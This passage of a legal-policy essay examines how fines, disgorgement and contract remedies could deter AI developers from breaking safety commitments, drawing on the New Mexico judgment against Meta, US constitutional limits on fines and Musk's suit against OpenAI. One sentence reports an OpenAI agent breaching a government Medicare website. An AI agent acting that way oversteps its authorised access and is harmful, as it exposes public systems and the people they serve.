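The US federal government has relied on promises from AI companies. Companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026 ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI). According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), six companies have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. The accord is voluntary and can't create a fine, which would require a statute. A company that breaks it risks criticism and the government's displeasure. If the company also falsely tells the public that it is complying, a state attorney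 general could try to sue it for deception.

A Senate bill would go further. Mills reports that Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act on 24 September 2026. It would create an AI Safety Board in the Department of Commerce to set enforceable standards, with civil penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day. By early October the Senate had not scheduled a committee vote.

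A daily fine suits a continuing breach, but this one is far too small. The developer in the example gains $400 million in two months, or about $6.7 million a day, and would pay at most $250,000 a day, or $15 million over 60 days. With a 25% chance of being sanctioned, the fine would have to be about $27 million a day to offset the gain, or $1.6 billion in total. At the bill's rate, a single violation would have to last more than 17 years to reach that total.

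| Penalty for the skipped test | Largest fine | Developer's expected profit at a 25% sanction probability |
|---|---|---|
| California, or a first violation in New York | $1 million | $399.75 million |
| Later violation in New York | $3 million | $399.25 million |
| Schatz–Warner bill, one violation for 60 days | $15 million | $396.25 million |
| EU, turnover of $10 billion | $300 million | $325 million |
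| EU, turnover of $53.3 billion | $1.6 billion | about zero |
| EU, turnover of $200 billion | $6 billion | loss of $1.1 billion |

The main proposal in the U.S. House, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would affect what counts as a breach. The text posted on Representative Lori Trahan's website lists Representative Jay Obernolte as the member introducing it. Like California's law, the bill would require large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework. But it would also have a Commerce Department official set minimum requirements for those frameworks, so a company could not escape liability by publishing a vague one. A developer could still change its framework if it published a justification within 30 days, though presumably the new version could not fall below the minimum requirements.

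The House bill also uses a different test for which developers it covers. California's fines depend on revenue, so they don't apply to a company that has spent billions on a powerful model but sold little. The House bill would cover a company with as little as $50 million in revenue over three years if it had also spent at least $1 billion on AI development. Such a company may be the hardest to deter, since it has few sales to protect and a strong reason to release first.

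For the largest developers, the bill adds an outside assessment of whether they have reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. It defines risk as acceptable when a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks, given the likelihood and size of both. This test resembles Becker's weighing of gains against harms, and a developer accused of failing it could argue for years about the probability of a catastrophe.

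Congress could also remove the state penalties. Mills describes a House discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, that would override state laws on AI development for three years.

Australia has announced plans to penalize AI companies but has not announced any amounts. After an OpenAI agent breached a government Medicare website, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said in November 2026 that frontier companies could face criminal charges for failing to prevent harmful conduct. AAP's *Good cop, bad cop* (2026) quotes Olivia Shen, an expert on national security and AI, as suggesting that Australia's planned "digital duty of care" for social media companies may be the model. Fines under that duty go up to 109.2 million Australian dollars, which is also far below the gain in the example. The government has resisted fines based on a share of global revenue.

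Shen points out that AI companies can leave a small market if they decide that staying isn't worth the risk. This limits how much a fine can deter, whatever the statute allows. A developer with few assets in a country will leave instead of paying a fine that exceeds what it expects to earn there. If Australia brought a developer $200 million in future profit, a $1.6 billion fine might deter no more than a $200 million one. Larger fines can still add deterrence in the EU because its market is much larger.

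### How $5,000 became $219.5 billion

A court in New Mexico, a state of about two million people, has ordered a far larger payment than any of these AI laws would allow in a comparable case. The case concerns a company's public promises about its own conduct, though it does not involve AI models.

New Mexico's Unfair Practices Act allows a penalty of up to $5,000 for each wilful violation. The state's attorney general sued Meta under the act in 2021, after Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, used a personality quiz to obtain data from roughly 87 million Facebook profiles. Meta had told users that they controlled their data. *Meta has strong chance of getting $25 billion New Mexico penalty slashed* (Knauth and Novak Jones, 2026) reports that on 25 September 2026 the jury found 26 of 29 challenged statements misleading. The statements covered privacy and the handling of hate speech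 and misinformation.

The penalty then depended on how violations were counted. EconoTimes' *New Mexico Judge Orders Meta to Pay $25 Billion Over Facebook Conduct* (2026) explains that jurors could count one violation for every New Mexican whom a statement could reasonably be expected to reach. The state did not have to prove that anyone had seen or relied on the statement. The count came to 43,899,720 violations for deceptive practices and five for unconscionable ones. According to The Dispute Index's *Meta disputes New Mexico's $25 billion Facebook penalty* (2026), the court calculated a penalty of $219,498,600,000, or $5,000 for each deceptive-practice violation.

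Other ways of counting would have given very different totals for the same conduct:

| One violation for | Number of violations | Maximum at $5,000 each |
|---|---|---|
| each misleading statement | 26 | $130,000 |
| each resident of the state | 2.1 million | $10.5 billion |
| each statement and each resident it was expected to reach | 43.9 million | $219.5 billion |

Judge Francis Mathew found that Meta's conduct justified the top rate. His reasons, quoted by Vanian (2026) in *Meta ordered to pay $25 billion penalty in New Mexico*, include the number and duration of the violations, the range of subjects, the size of the audience and the role of senior leaders. Mathew considered the misstatements intentional and systematic. Hendricks (2026), in *'No corporation is too powerful'*, describes some of the evidence. Facebook kept making the promises after its employees had warned that it couldn't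 keep them. It had also vowed to tell users when apps misused their data, but notified the users of only two apps out of thousands.

Mathew nevertheless cut the total to $25 billion, or about $570 per violation. The state had asked for $35 billion to $40 billion, and Meta had argued for no more than $3.45 billion.

None of these figures came from an estimate of what Meta had gained. The state seemed to be seeking more general deterrence. *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users* (Schuettler, 2026) reports that its lawyers argued the company would change only if the penalty affected its share price. The shares were trading 2% higher after the announcement. This is poor evidence that the penalty doesn't hurt, because investors may have feared a larger sum or expected an appeal court to reduce this one, and Meta was due to publish its quarterly results the same day. But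 the rise does suggest that $25 billion isn't an alarming amount for a company worth $1.8 trillion.

Judge Mathew came closest to addressing what Meta gained when writing that the wrongdoing concerned how Facebook "induces people onto the platform and ultimately keeps them there" (quoted in MediaPost's *Meta Fined $25B Over Privacy, Content Moderation*, 2026). If false promises about privacy brought in users and advertising, some of Meta's revenue was a gain from the breach. A court that wanted to remove the profit would have had to estimate that amount.

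Meta told ABC News that it would appeal (*Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for violating consumer protection*, 2026). Its chief legal officer called the lawsuit an attempt "to impose a tax on speech". Peter Ormerod, a law professor whom Knauth and Novak Jones interviewed, considers the counting rule the weakest part of the judgment, because the state never proved that any particular person saw a statement. Eric Goldman, another law professor, suspects duplicate counting and asked how often one company can deceive the same person. A third, Daryl Lim, said the penalty's size alone won't get it overturned, because the legislature chose to allow a fine for every wilful violation.

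ABC News' *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users* (2026) reports that Meta has also argued that the law doesn't protect residents who weren't using Facebook. The state had 1.4 million active users, so under that reading the maximum penalty for a statement to all of them would be $7 billion instead of $10.5 billion. That would reduce the judgment's legal basis, but the maximum would still be far above Meta's own figure.

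The appeal could take three or four years, according to the attorney general, Raúl Torrez, while the penalty accrues interest at 15% a year. That is about $10.3 million a day, or $15 billion over four years if the interest is simple. A rate this high largely removes the advantage of stalling, but it applies only from the judgment onward. The statements date from 2010 to 2021, and at a 15% discount rate, a dollar that Meta pays in 2026 is equivalent to about 50 cents in 2021 or 11 cents in 2010. Olson (2026), in *Meta's $42B in penalties is a warning to AI*, draws the lesson for AI companies that a product can change the world long before a court rules on its safeguards.

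Meta also could not easily have foreseen the amount. Hendricks reports that it paid $459 million in the summer of 2026 to resolve the cases of 46 states and two territories, an average of under $10 million each. New Mexico alone then won more than fifty times that total. In a separate child safety case, the New Mexico Department of Justice lists 75,000 violations under the same act at the same $5,000 each, for a penalty of $375 million. The maximum in the Facebook case was higher only because there were almost 600 times as many violations.

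If the maximum penalty could be anywhere from $130,000 to $219.5 billion, depending on a rule that a court will choose years later, the threat may barely deter an optimistic company and deter a cautious one far too much. Meta warned in a filing that legitimate businesses would "flee New Mexico in droves", according to MediaPost's *Meta Blasts New Mexico Request For $40 Billion Fine* (2026). That is a litigant's prediction, but it reflects the concern Craswell and Hylton raised about very large penalties for breaking rules whose application a company can't predict.

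SB 53 also sets its maximum per violation and gives no rule for counting violations. Prosecutors would need 1,600 of them to reach $1.6 billion. A single skipped test looks like one violation, or perhaps one for each day or each model. If the developer falsely told the public that it had run the test, New Mexico's method could count one violation for every person the statement was expected to reach, so an expected audience of 1,600 would be enough. California's courts might well refuse to read a transparency law that way. Legislators who want a penalty that large would do better to specify the amount and the unit of counting than to leave the counting to prosecutors.

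### What the US Constitution allows

The Eighth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids excessive fines. In the leading case, *United States v. Bajakajian* (1998), a man tried to fly out of Los Angeles with $357,144 in cash without reporting it. Carrying the money was legal, but the law required him to report any sum above $10,000. The government tried to confiscate all the cash. The Supreme Court ruled, by five votes to four, that a fine is unconstitutional if it is "grossly disproportional" to the gravity of the offence, and that confiscating the full amount would be unconstitutional for this reason.

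The majority reasoned that the money came from lawful activity and that Bajakajian was neither a drug trafficker nor a money launderer, the people Congress had aimed the law at. It also reasoned that the federal sentencing guidelines set a maximum fine of $5,000 for the offence, and that the harm was small, because if he had succeeded, the government would have lost only the information that the cash had left the country.

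An AI developer could make the same argument about a safety report it never filed, or about a test it skipped if the model turned out to be harmless. The comparison fails in one important respect, because a large frontier developer is the kind of offender an AI safety law is aimed at. A $1.6 billion fine would also be based on a $400 million gain from the breach, whereas Bajakajian gained almost nothing by failing to fill in a form. But under *Bajakajian*, a court compares the fine with the seriousness of the offence, and it need not accept that a low chance of getting caught makes an offence more serious.

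In *Timbs v. Indiana* (2019), the Supreme Court held that the ban on excessive fines also binds the states. It has not decided whether the ban protects companies. Colorado's supreme court ruled that it does in the same year, in a case about Dami Hospitality, a hotel company that owed $841,200 in daily fines for failing to insure its workers. The court also held that judges should weigh each daily fine, rather than the total, against the offence. That approach favours laws like the Schatz–Warner bill, because a $250,000 fine is hard to call excessive for a day on which a developer earns millions from a breach. By the same reasoning, $570 for one deceptive statement to one person looks modest, so Meta would have to challenge the number of violations instead.

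Other courts look at the total. In *Wakefield v. ViSalus* (2022), a marketing company had made about 1.85 million unlawful automated calls and owed $925 million at the statutory minimum of $500 per call. A federal appeals court accepted that the total could violate the Constitution even if $500 for a single call did not, and sent the case back for reconsideration. Meta's appeal may also depend on whether the court judges the total or the amount per violation.

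That case rested on a different rule, the guarantee of due process, which prevents a state from taking property by arbitrary punishment. The Supreme Court has used this rule mainly against punitive damages, which juries award to private plaintiffs on top of compensation. In *BMW of North America v. Gore* (1996), a buyer discovered that BMW had repainted his new car before selling it. His loss was $4,000, and the Alabama courts awarded him $2 million in punitive damages. The Supreme Court found the award grossly excessive and told courts to consider how reprehensible the conduct was, how the award compares with the actual or potential harm, and what fines the law sets for similar conduct.

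In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court tightened the limit on punitive damages relative to harm. It struck down a jury's award of $145 million against an insurer that had caused $1 million of harm, and wrote that few awards above a single-digit ratio to compensation will satisfy due process. Utah's supreme court had defended the award partly by arguing that the insurer would be punished in at most one of every 50,000 cases. This argument relies on the multiplier, which raises a penalty to offset a low chance of punishment. The Supreme Court answered that it had little to do with the harm to the plaintiffs, but noted that a higher ratio might be acceptable where an injury is hard to detect.

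These ratios don't apply directly to civil penalties. Penalties fixed by a legislature fall under an older, more lenient standard from *St. Louis, Iron Mountain & Southern Railway v. Williams* (1919). A railway had overcharged passengers by 66 cents and owed each of them a $75 penalty. The Supreme Court upheld the penalty, though it was more than a hundred times the overcharge, because the Court would strike down a penalty only if it was wholly out of proportion to the offence and obviously unreasonable. The Court also allowed legislatures to consider how many opportunities a company has to commit the offence and how much the public needs companies to obey the rule. This reasoning, unlike that in *State Farm*, comes close to accepting a multiplier.

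A fine of $1.6 billion for the skipped test would therefore be more likely to be upheld if a legislature had authorised it in advance. A jury award of the same size would probably not be upheld if nobody had suffered a loss, because the court would have almost nothing to compare it with. Courts can also consider potential harm. In *TXO Production Corp. v. Alliance Resources* (1993), the Supreme Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages on a $19,000 loss, partly because the scheme could have cost its victim millions. Applying this reasoning to AI would require a dollar estimate of the harm from a catastrophe that didn't happen.

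The low maximum fines in today's state laws also make large punitive damages harder to defend. Under *Gore*, courts compare a punitive award with the fines for similar conduct, so a developer facing a billion-dollar award for breaking its framework could point out that California's legislature thought $1 million was enough. A statute that set the maximum at a multiple of the developer's gain, and recorded the legislature's evidence on how often breaches go unpunished, would give judges a different benchmark. A multiple of four is easier to defend than one of a hundred, and a smaller multiple is enough to deter when breaches are punished more often. Money spent on raising the chance that a breach is punished therefore also makes the fine more likely to survive an appeal.

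## Can courts take back the profits of a broken promise?

California can fine the developer in the example at most $1 million for skipping its safety test. Disgorgement would target the $400 million gain. US courts often order it when a company has deceived people or abused a position of trust, but seldom when it has merely broken a promise. Most safety commitments are promises to the public, so anyone seeking the developer's profits will usually have to prove deception.

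### A remedy that judges invented

Most of the modern law comes from cases brought by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets. Congress created the SEC in the 1930s and at first let it ask courts only for injunctions, which here means orders not to break the law again. In the 1960s the SEC sued insiders at Texas Gulf Sulphur, a mining company, who had bought its shares after learning of a rich, unannounced ore strike. An injunction alone would have let them keep their profits. In *SEC v. Texas Gulf Sulphur* (1970), a federal judge ordered them to give up the profits, although no statute provided for this, and an appeal court agreed the following year.

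The judge wanted to remove the reward for breaking securities law and to deter others. Other courts copied the order, and the SEC began to ask for more. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Sripetch v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (2026) recounts that the agency began sending money to the Treasury instead of to victims, and that the sums often exceeded the defendant's gains.

In *Kokesh v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (2017), the U.S. Supreme Court put a time limit on disgorgement, the court-ordered surrender of wrongful profits. Charles Kokesh had concealed the misappropriation of $34.9 million from four investment companies between 1995 and 2009. A trial court ordered him to give up all of it, plus $18.1 million in interest. But federal law gives agencies only five years to seek a penalty, and $29.9 million came from older violations. The justices unanimously held that this limit applied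 to disgorgement because it was a penalty. The SEC sought it for a wrong against the public, used it to deter, and often compensated no one with the money.

A time limit helps a developer that can hide its breach. In *Gabelli v. SEC* (2013), the Supreme Court ruled that the five-year limit runs from the fraud itself, even if nobody discovers it until later. If a developer skipped a test in 2027 and an employee revealed this in 2033, an agency bound by that rule could recover nothing. Congress eased the problem for the SEC in 2021 by allowing it ten years to seek disgorgement for certain serious violations, such as intentional fraud, and five for the rest.

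In *Liu v. SEC* (2020), the Supreme Court ruled by eight votes to one that the SEC could take only net profits and had to seek them on behalf of victims. Charles Liu and Xin Wang had raised nearly $27 million from foreign investors through a US immigration programme, according to the American Law Institute's *U.S. Supreme Court Cites Restitution Third*. The lower courts had ordered them to give up substantially all of it, without deducting even legitimate business expenses, as SCOTUSblog explains.

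These limits came from the statute the SEC was using, which allowed "equitable relief". Equity refers to remedies that English courts developed for cases where ordinary damages were inadequate. Courts of equity took away wrongful gains but refused to impose penalties. A court applying *Liu* therefore couldn't multiply the developer's $400 million gain by four to allow for a 25% chance of punishment. A separate civil penalty would have to make up the difference.

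### The consumer regulator's longer route

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices deceptive business practices, so it would be the natural federal agency to pursue a developer for false safety claims. For decades lower courts let it recover money under section 13(b) of its founding statute, which mentions only injunctions. According to the Congressional Research Service's *AMG Capital Management v. FTC*, those courts relied on older Supreme Court decisions that gave judges wide powers unless Congress had limited them. In 2019 one appeals court reversed its position and stopped allowing the FTC to recover money under that section.

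Two years later, the U.S. Supreme Court ended the practice in *AMG Capital Management, LLC v. Federal Trade Commission* (2021). It unanimously reversed an order requiring Scott Tucker to pay $1.27 billion over deceptive payday loans, holding that section 13(b) does not authorise restitution or disgorgement.

The FTC can still recover money, but it must win an order against the company in its own administrative proceedings before it goes to court, as Cleary Gottlieb's *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021) explains. In court it must show that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent, and the award must redress an injury to consumers. The injury requirement would be hard to meet for the skipped test, because the developer's customers got a better model two months early and most would struggle to identify an injury worth $400 million.

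The FTC has more power over a company that breaks its promises a second time. Facebook settled an FTC privacy case in 2012 by accepting an order governing its conduct, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating that order. A developer that settled a case by accepting an order to run its promised tests would face similar fines if it later skipped one.

### Must anyone have lost money?

Ongkaruck Sripetch ran fraudulent schemes involving at least 20 penny-stock companies. In some, he and his partners acquired cheap shares, promoted them and sold when the price rose. Sripetch agreed to let a court order disgorgement, but when the SEC asked for more than $4.1 million, he objected that the agency had no evidence that investors had lost money. On 4 June 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected his objection.

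Justice Neil Gorsuch's opinion relied on old property disputes. In one, a Kentucky man opened a cave to tourists, although about a third of it lay under a neighbour's land. The neighbour could not reach the cave from his own property and lost nothing, but the court awarded him a third of the profits. In another, a coal company had permission to carry coal from one tract across the plaintiff's land, but also used the same railway to carry coal from elsewhere. The landowner admitted almost no damage, but the company still had to pay $500 for the benefit it gained.

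This removes an obstacle to cases over broken safety commitments, because a skipped test usually causes no measurable loss unless an accident follows. But in each of these cases the defendant had interfered with somebody's legal right. The neighbour owned part of the cave, whereas members of the public own no comparable share in a developer's pledge. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, had warned the Court that the SEC might seek profits from violations that infringe no investor's rights. The justices didn't decide whether the SEC may do so, because Sripetch hadn't disputed that he violated his investors' rights.

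The justices also didn't decide where the money must go. Morgan Lewis' *A Unanimous Supreme Court Upholds SEC Disgorgement Powers* (2026) describes the SEC's position that the 2021 amendment lets it send disgorged profits to the Treasury without connecting them to particular victims. A related question, left over from *Liu*, is what happens when returning money to investors isn't feasible. Both questions matter for AI because, if every award needs identifiable victims, a breach that exposed millions of people to a slightly higher risk might support no award at all.

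*Supreme Court Rejects Investor Loss Requirement for SEC Disgorgement*, by Cadigan, Shah and Skey, reports that the SEC won $10.8 billion in disgorgement and interest in fiscal year 2025, much of it from one long-running case. Justice Clarence Thomas, who joined the *Sripetch* opinion and also wrote separately, cited $6.1 billion in orders for 2024, when the agency returned only $345 million to victims. The SEC replied that it had collected less than the $6.1 billion and that it earmarks for distribution 88% of what it collects.

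### Judge or jury?

Thomas also wanted to settle whether a defendant can demand a jury before giving up profits. The US Constitution's Seventh Amendment guarantees a jury in the kinds of civil cases that common-law courts heard in the eighteenth century. It doesn't apply to cases in equity, which judges decided alone.

The SEC used its own tribunal to fine a hedge-fund manager and his firm $300,000 for fraud. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that they had a right to a jury, because a fine meant to punish is a common-law remedy. An order that only returns unjustly obtained money is equitable, so the SEC still seeks disgorgement without a jury.

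Thomas argues that modern disgorgement isn't an equitable remedy. Courts of equity traditionally made a trustee, or someone in a similar position, surrender profits to the person whose property he had misused, but the SEC entrusts nothing to the people it sues and has no prior claim to their money. Since 2021, the statute has also listed disgorgement separately from "equitable relief", with its own time limits, which would be pointless if one included the other. Thomas also argues that an agency that keeps much of the money is running a system of fines.

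Federal appeals courts already disagree about this. Bloomberg Tax's *What the SEC Gave Up to Win Its Supreme Court Disgorgement Case* sees significance in Gorsuch citing *Jarkesy* when he discussed what would follow if the SEC used disgorgement to punish. Baker and Erroll (2026), in *Supreme Court Reaffirms Disgorgement in Sripetch, But Jury Question Looms*, note that Gorsuch co-wrote a 2016 memorandum proposing jury trials as the default in civil cases.

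A right to a jury would make cases slower and harder to predict, and an agency could no longer take a company's profits in its own tribunal. But it would not necessarily make developers safer from disgorgement, since juries found against both Kokesh and Meta. If disgorgement isn't equitable, the SEC could also seek a broader remedy by arguing that the limits in *Liu* no longer apply, including the rule that the money must go to victims.

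### Profits from a broken contract

If the developer broke a contract but deceived nobody, the usual remedy is damages, which cover the other party's loss. If the breach earns more than that, the developer can pay the damages and keep the difference. Many economists defend this as efficient, which is one reason why it is "quite controversial" for courts to take the profit, as Smith puts it in *The Supreme Court's New Equity*.

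In 2010 the American Law Institute, an organisation of judges, lawyers and scholars, proposed an exception in section 39 of its *Restatement (Third) of Restitution and Unjust Enrichment*. Restatements are summaries of the law that judges often follow but don't have to. Section 39 lets the injured party claim the profit from a breach instead of damages if the breach was deliberate and damages would protect that party inadequately. Damages are usually inadequate when they wouldn't buy an equivalent of what was promised. The profit is what the breaching party gained beyond what it would have earned by keeping the promise, including any expense it saved.

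A skipped safety test meets nearly all of these conditions. The developer knows that it hasn't run the test, it gains $400 million, and nobody can buy an equivalent test because only the developer has the model. The only unmet condition is that somebody must have a contract to enforce.

The most prominent use of the idea came in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Kansas v. Nebraska* (2015). The two states share a river under a compact, an agreement that counts as federal law because Congress approved it. In 2005 and 2006 Nebraska used about 17% more water than its share, costing Kansas $3.7 million. Water was worth far more on Nebraska's farms than on Kansas's, so Nebraska could take it, pay damages and still profit. Justice Elena Kagan called this "nearly a recipe for breach". The Court voted six to three to make Nebraska pay $1.8 million of its gain on top of the $3.7 million.

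Nebraska had not set out to break the agreement. Its legislature took a year and a half to change the state's water law, and the plans that followed required only a 5% cut in groundwater pumping, with no means of enforcing it. The majority considered this reckless and held that recklessness was enough to justify taking back gains from the breach. A developer that promised a set of tests and never hired enough people to run them would be in a similar position.

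Thomas argued in dissent that disgorgement, if available for breach of contract at all, requires a deliberate breach, and that section 39 had little support in decided cases. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote separately that such sections describe what their drafters would like the law to be. The majority's reasoning also limits the precedent, because it stressed two points that would not help a customer suing a software company: the compact was federal law, and Kansas, being downstream, was vulnerable to Nebraska's actions.

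The award was probably too small to remove the profit. Nebraska paid $5.5 million in total, so it still profited if its gain exceeded about one and a half times Kansas's loss. The court-appointed expert thought the gain was likely several times the loss, but gave no dollar estimate. Kansas suggested amounts from $3.7 million to roughly $25 million. The majority admitted it couldn't be sure why the expert chose $1.8 million, but accepted the figure because Nebraska had since reformed its water controls and kept to the agreement.

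### Two spies and their publishers

An older case about a memoir is closer to a skipped safety test. Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, had signed an agreement to submit anything he wrote about the agency for review before publication, but he published a book about the fall of Saigon without doing so. The government conceded, for the purposes of the lawsuit, that the book revealed no classified information. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court still awarded the government all his profits from the book. The Court reasoned that evading review harmed intelligence work in ways no court could measure in money, and that punitive damages would be unpredictable.

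Snepp lost his profits for avoiding a check he had promised to submit to, even though it might have found nothing. Under that reasoning, a developer could not defend itself by showing that its untested model turned out to be harmless. But Snepp had a signed agreement with the government, and the Court emphasised his position of trust.

In England, *Attorney General v Blake* (2000) let the government recover profits without relying on a position of trust. George Blake, a British intelligence officer, signed a promise in 1944 not to disclose official information. He later spied for the Soviet Union, escaped from prison in 1966 and published his memoirs in 1990. By then the information was no longer secret, so the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, relied on the broken contract alone and awarded the government the roughly £90,000 that Blake's publisher still owed him.

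Lord Nicholls, who gave the leading judgment, reserved this remedy for exceptional cases in which ordinary remedies are inadequate. A cynical and deliberate breach is not enough by itself. He said courts should ask in particular whether the claimant had a legitimate interest in preventing the defendant's profitable activity. A year later, a High Court judge applied the decision to a petrol station that had broken a pricing agreement with Esso, which could not prove how many sales it had lost.

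English courts have been cautious about this remedy since *Blake*. In *One Step v Morris-Garner* (2018), the sellers of a care business promised not to compete with it and then did. A lower court would have awarded the business the fee it could have charged for releasing them from the promise. The UK Supreme Court refused and told the trial judge to measure the actual financial loss. It allowed such hypothetical fees only where the right breached resembles a valuable asset, such as property or confidential information, and it treated *Blake* as exceptional.

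Unlike someone who had only read a developer's promises on its website, a government that had signed a testing agreement with the developer would have a fair argument under *Snepp* or *Blake*, because its interest in preventing an untested release is obvious and its loss is hard to measure.

### Whom did the developer promise?

A contract normally requires an exchange. A promise to the public can meet this requirement if people have to do something in return. In *Carlill v Carbolic Smoke Ball Company*, an English case of the 1890s, a company advertised a £100 reward to anyone who caught influenza after using its inhaler as directed, and said it had deposited £1,000 in a bank to show that it was serious. Mrs Carlill bought the inhaler, used it, fell ill and won her £100. An AI developer that publishes a safety framework does not ask its readers to do anything in return.

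US judges have been sceptical of claims based on general company policies. After Northwest Airlines gave passenger records to NASA for security research, passengers sued over the privacy policy on its website. A federal judge in Minnesota ruled in 2004 that the policy was not a contract, and noted that the passengers did not claim to have read it. Courts sometimes enforce a promise made for nothing in return if someone reasonably relied on it, but they can limit the award to what that person lost by relying on it.

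Companies' pledges to the White House and at Seoul have the same weakness, because the governments gave no binding promise or payment in return. A government could fix this by making a specific safety test a condition of a contract to buy the model. It could then sue for breach, and the contract could state that the developer forfeits its profits from an early release. Business customers could ask for similar terms, although software contracts often limit the seller's liability to the fees paid.

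Deception law avoids most of these problems. It does not require an exchange, and New Mexico did not have to prove that anyone had relied on Meta's statements or even seen them. Regulators generally consider how a reasonable reader would understand a statement, which makes it harder for a developer to defend its own narrow interpretation. A court might still side with the developer if the wording were truly ambiguous.

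Deception law penalises hiding a breach much more reliably than the breach itself, because a broken promise is not automatically a deception. Suppose a developer publishes its promise in January and means to keep it. In June it decides to skip the test but leaves the promise on its website, and in July it releases the model with a statement that it followed its framework. The January promise was honest, but the developer starts misleading people in June, and its July statement is false. If it had announced in June that it was dropping the test, an attorney general would have had little to sue over.

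Disgorgement covers only profits that the wrong caused. If the wrong is the false statement, the developer can argue that its $400 million came from releasing early, and that customers would have bought the model even if they had known about the missing test. The attorney general may then have to show that the truth would have driven customers away or forced a delay.

### California's disgorgement statute

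In 2023, California gave its attorney general a new way to recover profits. Section 12527.6 of the Government Code lets a court order disgorgement when the attorney general sues under the state's unfair competition or false advertising laws. District attorneys and some city attorneys can also enforce those laws, but they cannot seek this remedy.

Private plaintiffs can't seek it either. They may sue only if they lost money or property, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Unfair competition and false advertising* (2023), and they can recover only what the company took from them. The state's supreme court set that limit on recovery in *Korea Supply v. Lockheed Martin* (2003). A broker claimed to have lost a commission of more than $30 million because a rival supplier won a military contract through bribery. The court refused to award the broker the rival's profits because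 the broker had never owned that money.

The statute also suits safety commitments because the attorney general doesn't have to find people whom the skipped test harmed, which avoids the question about victims that *Sripetch* left open in federal law. The profits go into a fund that can pay victims of other consumer frauds whose wrongdoers never paid them. The committee's examples include the victims of Corinthian Colleges, a for-profit chain, who received little or nothing from a $1.1 billion judgment against it.

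The unfair competition law covers any business practice that another law forbids, as well as false statements. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own safety frameworks, so the attorney general could argue that skipping a promised test is unfair competition, even if the developer told no lies. The wrong would then be the early release itself, which is directly connected to the $400 million. The developer would reply that the legislature set a limit of $1 million in SB 53 and did not intend the state to collect 400 times as much under an older law. That objection is serious, but legislators could resolve it by adding disgorgement to SB 53.

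When deciding whether to order disgorgement, and how much, the court must consider the civil penalties and restitution it has ordered, along with any other appropriate factors. The statute gives no formula, but a judge might subtract the penalties and restitution from the developer's gain. If the developer had gained $400 million and already paid $300 million in penalties and $50 million in restitution, the judge would then order only $50 million in disgorgement. With a 25% chance of being sanctioned, the developer would still have expected to make $300 million from the breach.

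To remove that expected profit, the judge would have to order full disgorgement and add about $1.2 billion in penalties. The unfair competition law caps penalties at $2,500 per violation, so this would take at least 480,000 violations. The court could conceivably find that many if it counts each person who received a false statement as a separate violation, but not if it counts a skipped test as a single violation. When setting penalties, the judge may consider how serious, persistent and wilful the misconduct was, and how much the company is worth. A company's wealth could therefore justify a larger penalty, even though it has no bearing on the size of the profit.

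The attorney general has four years to bring an unfair competition claim. The Seventh Amendment does not bind state courts, so a ruling in Thomas's favour would not directly change these cases. California's supreme court held in 2020 that the state constitution gives defendants no right to a jury when the government seeks civil penalties under the two laws. The same reasoning should apply to disgorgement, which is closer to traditional equity than a penalty is.

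### Investors, shareholders and charities

A developer that sells shares to the public also makes promises to investors. If it falsely told them that it had completed a safety test, and the test mattered to the value of the shares, the SEC could sue for fraud. General statements that a company is committed to safety are usually too vague to support such a claim. The SEC accepts that it can take only profits causally connected to the violation, and a lie to investors mainly raises the share price. If the company sold $10 billion of shares at a price 2% too high, the natural award would be about $200 million. The $400 million from customers would be harder to recover. Shareholders who sue on their own behalf generally recover their losses, whatever the company gained.

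Anthropic's duty to balance profit against its public purpose is harder still for outsiders to enforce. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue over that duty, and they must hold at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. They sue on the company's behalf, so any money they recover from directors goes to the company. The lawsuit may discipline the directors, but it can't take the profits of a breach away from the company.

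Charitable duties give courts more power over profits. People who manage a charity's assets hold a position of trust, as Snepp did, and if they profit by misusing those assets, a court can make them hand the gain to the charity even if it lost nothing. The state attorney general enforces these duties for the public. Donors can sometimes sue too, usually when they attached conditions to a gift or kept a special interest in it. Elon Musk relied on his donations when he sued OpenAI. But if the charity itself earned the extra $400 million, the remedy would change nothing, because the charity already has the money. It matters when the gain has gone to someone else, such as the charity's executives or the investors in a business it controls.

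## What happened when courts were asked to take OpenAI's gains?

OpenAI started in 2015 as a charity, and by May 2026 investors valued its business at $852 billion. If it broke its founding promise, the gain was enormous. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs a competitor, asked a federal court to take that gain back. A jury found that he had sued too late, so nobody decided whether OpenAI had broken the promise. In November 2026 California's attorney general also sued for OpenAI's profits, this time over a different promise that the company tested its models safely.

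### Musk's claims

Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million between 2016 and 2020. *Looking Past Valuation Headlines*, an analysis by the lawsuit-valuation company Darrow, lists five grants of $5 million, about $12.7 million in office rent and four Tesla cars for key employees. Musk left in 2018 after a dispute over control. A year later OpenAI set up a for-profit subsidiary that capped investors' profits, and Microsoft began investing, eventually putting in more than $13 billion. In October 2025 OpenAI reorganised the business as a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC. The charity, now the OpenAI Foundation, received a 26% stake.

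Musk sued OpenAI in state court in February 2024, dropped the case and sued again in federal court in August. Of his 26 claims, four against OpenAI reached trial: breach of charitable trust, unjust enrichment, fraud and constructive fraud (misleading someone in breach of a duty to them, even without meaning to deceive). Microsoft faced a claim that it had helped OpenAI breach the trust.

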